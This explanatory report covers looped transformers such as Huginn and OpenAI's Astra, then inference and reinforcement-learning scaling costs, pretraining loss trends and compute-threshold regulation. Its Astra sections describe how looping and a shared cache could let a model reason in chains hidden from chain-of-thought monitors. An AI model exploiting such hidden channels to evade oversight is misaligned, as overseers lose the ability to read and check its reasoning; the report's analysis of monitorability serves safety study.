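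Huginn can be roughly compared with OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took about as much compute per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. Over 800 billion tokens, that comes to about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, close to OLMo-2's 1.7 × 10^23. OLMo-2 solved 66.2 percent of GSM8K problems and uses a seventh as much compute per token as Huginn at inference. OLMo-2 also had better data and a more carefully tuned training run, so the design doesn't explain the whole gap, but looping had not yet been shown to be the better use of compute.

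Looping gives a model more steps of computation but no more room to store knowledge. On a set of elementary science questions, Huginn scored 38.2 percent and OLMo-2 scored 46.2 percent. When the prompt included a relevant fact, they scored 49.2 and 53.4 percent, which narrowed the gap by nearly half.

The model can also stop looping early, without the halting scores that Graves had to train. The software stops the loop when the model's predictions hardly change from one pass to the next. Questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than high-school mathematics questions. Stopping early barely lowered the score on a conversation test, from 5.63 to 5.56 out of 10.

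Each loop makes the user wait longer because it can't start until the previous one has finished. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that a standard KV cache also stores separate entries for every loop. Huginn at 32 loops would need a cache as deep as a 132-layer model's, which cancels much of the memory saved by storing weights for only eight layers. Geiping and colleagues found that loops could share a few cache slots, with later loops overwriting earlier ones' entries, and that four slots were enough to maintain the conversation score.

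### How many loops later models use

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi et al., 2025) treats a chain of thought as a kind of loop in which each pass through the model adds one token, and shows that a looped model can in theory simulate a chain of thought. In the paper's experiments, k layers looped L times came close to an ordinary model with k × L layers on many reasoning tasks, according to 凤凰网's summary in *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026).

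The number of loops has not kept rising since then. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 essay, includes a literature survey written by Claude Fable. According to this survey, Saunshi and colleagues looped four layers up to 12 times, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the total depth. Huginn's average of 32 loops is still the record for a model of its size or larger. Ouro, an open model from 2025, uses four loops, and Loopie, the largest open looped model by July 2026 with 20 billion parameters, uses two. In a 2026 experiment with small models, plain looping started to do worse somewhere between three and six loops and broke down at nine. For a given amount of compute, a few loops currently seem to work better than many.

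### The report about Astra

On September 1, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* brought recurrent depth to wide attention. An anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development had told the outlet that OpenAI's next model used the technique. The article warned that less of such models' thinking would be visible, but also mentioned that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

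Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, attributes the appeal of looping to efficiency. If a model runs all its layers twice, each token takes twice the arithmetic, so looping saves compute only if the model then writes less than half as many tokens or replaces a larger model.

*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the development would break one of the industry's few red lines.

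Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the number of operations that must happen one after another. He added that OpenAI cared deeply about being able to monitor the chain of thought and would share more about the architecture later.

This did not answer the critics' main worry. Several experts told Kahn that they were less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and take it further. The September essay describes a related fear, which Greenblatt also raised, that OpenAI might have trained Astra to use many loops but be running only a few, and could raise the number whenever competition demanded it. Huginn shows that this is possible, since it could use 64 loops although its training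 rarely included so many. Nobody can deepen an ordinary transformer that way once it is trained. But if large models gain little from more than a few loops, as results from open models suggest, companies have less reason to race toward deeper models.

### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) finds that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its training section describes reinforcement learning and a long chain of thought but does not mention layers or loops. The card's change log through September 29 lists no additions about the architecture.

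| Statement about Astra | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| It uses recurrent depth | The Information's anonymous source |
| Its depth is at most twice GPT-4's | Pachocki, publicly |
| Its reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's | OpenAI's system card |
| It runs three or four loops | A guess in the September essay |

It is unclear whether OpenAI has confirmed the loops. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of loops, which would amount to a confirmation. Hashim notes only that Pachocki didn't deny using them, and when Hashim asked for details, OpenAI referred him to Pachocki's post.

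The guess of three or four loops assumes that Astra stores somewhat fewer layers than GPT-4, but at least half as many. Running half as many layers four times would give twice GPT-4's depth. If only part of the model loops, the number of loops could be higher.

It is also unclear whether loops made the reasoning harder to follow. Tomek Korbak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, attributed the change to more capable models and not to the architecture, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Raschka, who treats the loops as a rumor in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), similarly points out that repeating layers adds hidden computation before each token, but so do extra layers, and that a larger model in the same family may also need fewer written steps. Testing this would require comparing a looped model with an ordinary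 one of equal depth and training, which only OpenAI could do for Astra.

Outsiders have asked for more information. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper that called on developers to report changes like this one. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* uses a definition from Google DeepMind to propose a standard way to measure how many consecutive steps a model can take without writing anything. Readers could use that measurement to check a claim like Pachocki's.

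### Why limited depth forces a model to write

Suppose a model can carry out 50 dependent steps per token, and doubling its depth raises this to 100. A calculation with 10,000 dependent steps then needs at least 100 written tokens instead of 200, and one with 80 steps no longer needs an intermediate result written down. Doubling the depth therefore lets the model do some short reasoning without writing it out, but a long proof or a large program still requires written intermediate steps. If Pachocki's figure refers to everything a model computes between one written token and the next, this is still true of Astra.

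The argument assumes that results from late layers can return to early ones only as written tokens. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that Huginn's shared cache breaks this assumption. With ten loops and five slots, the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. The next token's first loop therefore reads the previous token's sixth-loop result, and the next token builds on it and passes its own result on in the same way. Each token adds about five loops to the chain, so after 1,000 tokens the chain could be 5,000 loops long, although no token went through more than ten. The written words could be filler. OpenAI has not explained whether its figure covers one token or a whole answer, or how Astra's cache works.

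The same essay tested how many arithmetic steps OpenAI's models could do with no reasoning tokens. Astra had an even chance of solving calculations about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could manage, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. Some of this came from statistical shortcuts, but on new versions of the test designed to block them, Astra still led every other model by a factor of about three.

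That doesn't require a hidden channel, though it seems like a lot for a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4. The September essay cites an estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can do tasks that take people twice as long, without writing out its reasoning. At that rate, twice as many layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The estimate comes from open models that differed in other ways too, and repeated layers may help less than new ones. Better training could also teach a model to do more with the same depth.

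## Running costs and forecasts of AI progress, 2025 to 2026

From 2020 to 2024, the compute companies used to pretrain language models grew about fivefold a year, and many forecasts of AI progress assumed it would keep growing. By October 2025 the growth seemed to have slowed, and much of the recent improvement had come from reasoning models, which use more compute on each answer. Ord, who studies AI governance at Oxford, argued that further gains would come mainly from spending more to run the models, and that such progress would be hard to sustain.

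### Fixed costs and per-use costs

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every answer the model gives. Suppose training costs $1 billion and the computing for an ordinary answer costs one cent. Training adds a dollar to the cost of each answer if the model gives a billion answers, and one cent if it gives 100 billion. The computing for each answer costs one cent in both cases. If a better answer takes 30 times as many tokens, its computing costs 30 cents, no matter how many customers the developer has.

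Companies say little about how they divide their compute between training models and serving customers. Ord wrote in October 2025 that the major AI companies were already starting to use more compute for serving than for training, but gave no figures.

### How much of the gain came from longer answers

Ord first tried to measure how much of reasoning models' improvement came from better training and how much from longer answers. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its base model. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different token counts, then measured how far the base model's score fell below it. That gap is the gain from reinforcement learning at a fixed token count, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer chains of thought.

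| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest reasoning chains had about 30 times as many tokens as the base model's answers. Ord roughly estimated that the reinforcement learning had added only about 1 percent to the cost of training, so nearly all the added cost came from running the model.

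Two Epoch AI researchers, Anson Ho and Arden Berg, had tested the reasoning model with its thinking switched off and credited about half the gain to training and half to longer reasoning. Ord objects that even with thinking off, the model wrote about twice as much working as the base model, so some of the gain they credited to training came from length. His own split covers only one pair of models, and it depends on how the credit is divided, because the base model could not have made good use of chains 30 times as long without the training.

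### The slope calculation

The next question was what more reinforcement learning would buy. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, went back to OpenAI's two o1 charts, one for training compute and one for thinking time. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but the spacing of the marks shows that each covers a range of about 100 times. Ord read off the change in AIME accuracy over that range:

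- inference: from about 20 to 80 percent, or 60 / 2 = 30 points per tenfold increase
- reinforcement learning: from about 33 to 66 percent, or 33 / 2 = 16.5 points per tenfold increase

The slope for reinforcement learning is about half the slope for inference, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes 100 times more inference compute or 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

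The straight lines give 60 / 16.5 = 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times as much reinforcement learning. But accuracy can't follow a straight line all the way to 100 percent, and using odds instead of percentages gives a result closer to Ord's figure. Going from 20 to 80 percent raises the odds of a right answer from 1:4 to 4:1, a 16-fold increase, while going from 33 to 66 percent raises them about fourfold. If 100 times as much reinforcement learning multiplies the odds by four, 10,000 times as much multiplies them by 16.

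Ord found some support in later charts. OpenAI's combined training curve for o1 and o3 rises from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, which is close to the same slope. To reach the same scores, o1 used about three times as many tokens as o3. Ord took o3 to have had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and a threefold increase is about half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic axis. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 was similar on two benchmarks, but this supports the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, which Ord inferred from the pattern itself.

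### Why cheap gains would run out

Poor returns hardly mattered at first because reinforcement learning started from so little compute. If pretraining counts as 1, the arithmetic runs like this:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

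Moving down one row should improve the model about as much as letting it write three times as many tokens. Going from the first row to the second takes 9 percent more training compute and avoids tripling the running costs, which is well worth it for a company with many customers. Going from the third to the fourth takes five and a half times as much training compute as the third row. xAI said in July 2025 that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining, which puts that model in the third row. Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind and expected one more tenfold increase before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

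He also estimated how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match one step in the GPT series, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, where each step used about 100 times more pretraining compute. He took 100 times more training to be worth about 1,000 times more inference, and squared that to get a million times more reinforcement learning. This figure is very sensitive to the exchange rate between training and inference. At the rate Jones measured in Hex, 100 times more training is worth 225 times more search, and squaring that gives about 50,000. Either increase is out of reach for a company whose reinforcement learning already takes half its training compute.

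Ord concluded that longer inference was the main remaining way to use more compute. In his view, longer inference gives a model more time without making it more intelligent, so the industry "may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence".

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), accepts much of the argument. It agrees that when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, more thinking often looks more efficient than more reinforcement learning. It also agrees that training makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs, which have to be paid for each time.

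It disputes the 10,000-fold figure, which rests on a few points read from charts without numbers. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study of reinforcement learning, an improved method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. If the slope on the o1 chart doubled, 100 times more reinforcement learning would be worth 100 times more inference instead of ten times more. That study used much less compute than o1, so it shows only that the slope isn't fixed. OpenAI also had little reason to economize on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the total cost.

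The more important objection is that Ord looked at the newest models at the time of their release, and the running cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly afterward. To score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token, so this roughly ninefold drop in tokens cut the cost in dollars only about threefold. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold in a year, at the low end of the 5 to 10 times a year that Epoch AI gives as a very rough trend.

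Several things lower the cost. Distillation and better training let a smaller model do what once took a larger one, and newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar. Engineers also use the same chips more efficiently, for example by compressing the KV cache. Models also learn to reason more briefly. For example, Anthropic substantially shortened Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

Other estimates are much higher. Ruiloba Portilla calculated how fast the cost of running a broad set of benchmarks fell for models above various scores, and found a median fall of a factor of 73 a year. A weighted average of the same data gave 32,000, but removing one score level reduced that to 27. The outlier came from o1, which was so expensive for its ability that almost any later model looked like a huge saving. These figures are good evidence that costs are falling fast, but they vary too much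 to establish the rate. Epoch AI adds that all such estimates may overstate the fall, because distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use. It also notes that some abilities may require a minimum model size.

Both claims can be true, because the price of last year's abilities can fall while the price of this year's rises. Epoch AI's point implies that the high price delays wide use by a year or more but doesn't prevent it.

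### The pretraining record

Ord's forecast also rested on the claim that pretraining had stalled, and in November 2026 OpenAI published data that can be used to test that claim. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models had not trained on. As *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains, the loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average, over all tokens in the sample, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69.

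Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these results, excluding an internal OpenAI model that is also on their chart. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A model that gives the right token a 50 percent probability would reach about 51 percent after a year at the old rate, or about 58 percent after a year at the new one.

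The evidence supports Ord's claim that pretraining had stalled when he wrote. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that pretraining hardly improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and longer reasoning. Pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3, within about four months after Ord wrote about the stall.

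The new rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, with more chips still to be used. If so, the steep line shows one company catching up and should flatten out. Ord suspects a measurement artifact. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small. Its tokenizer also changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the flat stretch, but that change came well before the break. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training compute, which would show whether OpenAI got more from each FLOP or just used more of them.

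Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

### Did progress slow down?

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* later reported a doubling about every 3.5 months for models released since 2024, or roughly tenfold growth a year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described rapid improvement, but said it was becoming harder to measure. So there is no sign of the slowdown that Ord's argument implied.

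The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

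Two broader indexes of capability, ECI and MCI, stayed on trend while the loss departed from its trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR suggested a possible reason on December 5, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Better use of tokens could have kept the indexes rising through 2025 while pretraining did not improve, and pretraining gains could then have become the main source of the rise. METR offers this as a hypothesis in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

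Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. More inference compute, heavier reinforcement learning and written reasoning all arrived within the same few months, so benchmarks alone can't easily show how much each contributed. One of the paper's four measures showed no acceleration. It was built from a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, which leaves little room for the long, tool-assisted work that recent training has emphasized. Time horizons also depend on the token budget, as AISI's hacking tests showed, so a forecaster who extends the trend is partly assuming that spending will keep rising.

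A better pretrained model can also reduce running costs. Epoch AI notes that the amount of reasoning a model can do without writing anything down has been growing exponentially, which should shorten the chain of thought needed for some tasks. If this growth comes from larger models, each token will cost more, so the total cost will fall by a smaller percentage than the number of tokens.

### Expensive results as forecasts

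Because the cost of a given ability falls so fast, an expensive result today gives a rough forecast of what will be affordable later. Epoch AI's example is an AI that can rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. At a tenfold fall per year, the job costs $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. In general,

years to wait = log(cost now / affordable cost) / log(yearly fall in cost)

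| Cost must fall by | At 5 times a year | At 10 times a year | At 73 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 1 year | 0.5 years |
| 100 times | 2.9 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 years | 3 years | 1.6 years |

The attack on HAWK cost about $100,000 in July 2026. By this formula, work of that difficulty would cost about $1,000, which a student could afford, in the summer of 2028 at the middle rate or the spring of 2029 at the slow one. This forecast gives more warning than waiting for such work to become cheap, but it could fail if the trend slows, or if the cost of long research projects falls more slowly than the cost of the benchmarks behind these rates.

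This is one reason for evaluators to run some tests at prices no ordinary customer would pay. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research organization GovAI, Ord (2025) argues that the first systems to match people at some job may cost more to run than the people do. Policymakers could then watch demonstrations, and safety researchers could study the systems, before the systems have much effect on the economy. But if costs fall tenfold per year, a system that starts at ten times the cost of a person will cost the same as the person a year later.

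### How many AI workers the chips can run

Price and the supply of chips both limit AI labor. When a company finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run copies of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected this to allow millions of copies of a powerful model. But Ord points out that if the model's ability comes from using 100 times more inference per task, the same chips can do only 1 percent as many tasks in a given time.

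Suppose a company's chips can process 10 trillion tokens a day. In AISI's simulated network attack, the agents that succeeded used at least 1.5 million tokens for each hour a human expert would need. At that minimum rate, an eight-hour working day takes 12 million tokens, so the company can run about 830,000 AI workers. If the hardest work takes ten times as many tokens per hour, it can run 83,000. That is still a large workforce, but the difference would greatly affect forecasts of how fast AI will speed up research or replace jobs.

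A forecast therefore needs at least two dates, one for when an AI can first do a job at any price and another for when many copies can do it cheaply. Most improvements that lower the cost of an answer also increase the number of copies that can run at once. If a model writes a tenth as many tokens, the same chips can run ten times as many copies, and new chips add more.

High running costs also make stolen weights less valuable to a thief who wants to run a model on a large scale. The thief avoids the cost of training but still needs the chips to run it. Inference scaling helps a thief with only a few tasks in mind, such as designing a weapon, because a weaker model with a huge inference budget might be good enough.

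### Rules triggered by training compute

Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU AI Act places additional duties on general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 in combination with a company's revenue. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, and the thresholds exempt the great majority of AI companies from the rules. But training compute is a proxy for a model's ability, and it becomes less reliable when models can improve their answers by using more inference compute. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well below both thresholds, that performs like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference compute.

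That example is probably near the limit of what's possible. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that each tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times more inference, so three such cuts would take about 16,000 times more, which is similar. But of the techniques that Villalobos and Atkinson examined, only repeated sampling with answers that are easy to check can make up for a thousandfold cut in training, and it needs up to a million times more inference. Somebody might pay for that much inference to get a proof or a piece of working code. For most other uses, the gains would level off long before that point.

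Ruiloba Portilla found in public test results that scores leveled off as models used more tokens in every half-year period examined, and that models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. This is the main argument for keeping the thresholds, because models above them can also use extra inference and so are still likely to be the most capable. However, the data are seriously limited because they come from single runs and leave out repeated sampling, the technique that scales furthest. The number of tokens that models can use productively has also been growing on most of the benchmarks.

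The GovAI report considers several changes:

- Add a second, lower line. The rules would cover any model pretrained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also any model above roughly 10^24 that has had training to reason at length. This closes the gap at the price of a more complicated rule.
- Use tests of ability as the trigger, run with large inference budgets. The EU's AI Office already has the power to designate a model on the basis of its capabilities, while SB 53 does not allow this.
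- Take inference into account when assessing any covered model. The code of practice that accompanies the EU Act already requires this.

The second and third depend on evaluators being able to afford realistic budgets, which will be difficult if models keep improving when given far more compute per task than they used in training.

MIRI's governance team has a stricter aim, an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe. Its proposal would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and would require approval and oversight for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. The post-training limit would directly affect reasoning models, which learn to use long chains of thought through reinforcement learning. Grok 4's post-training took about 10^26 FLOP by Ord's estimate, a thousand times the limit. A separate cap on post-training limits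 inference scaling more than a lower cap on total training compute would, because it restricts the training that makes long inference worthwhile.

Inference during training poses a different problem, because a company can use expert iteration, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero, to improve a series of models before releasing any of them. The EU Act counts this compute toward its threshold, but the duties apply only once a company puts the model on the European market, so it could go through several rounds before then without telling anyone. Ord therefore suggests requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do, including unreleased ones. Ruiloba Portilla considers inference during training the more serious threat to thresholds, because falling inference costs make the training material cheap to produce. Public data can't show whether any company is running such a cycle.

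Pachocki has proposed another kind of trigger, in which companies would agree not to train models below a certain pretraining loss until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. Unlike a FLOP limit, a loss limit would still apply to a company that found a more efficient way to train. But it would not measure reasoning ability, and would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as equals. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and listed three drawbacks that a full set of limits would need to address. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's concerns, a cap on pretraining would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, and they could use the pause to find better training methods.

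Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the limit but prefer other proposals. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. The measure is also open to cheating. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite loss but could still be extremely capable. They want outside experts to inspect the training data and methods, because an auditor would spot that trick at once but might miss subtler versions.
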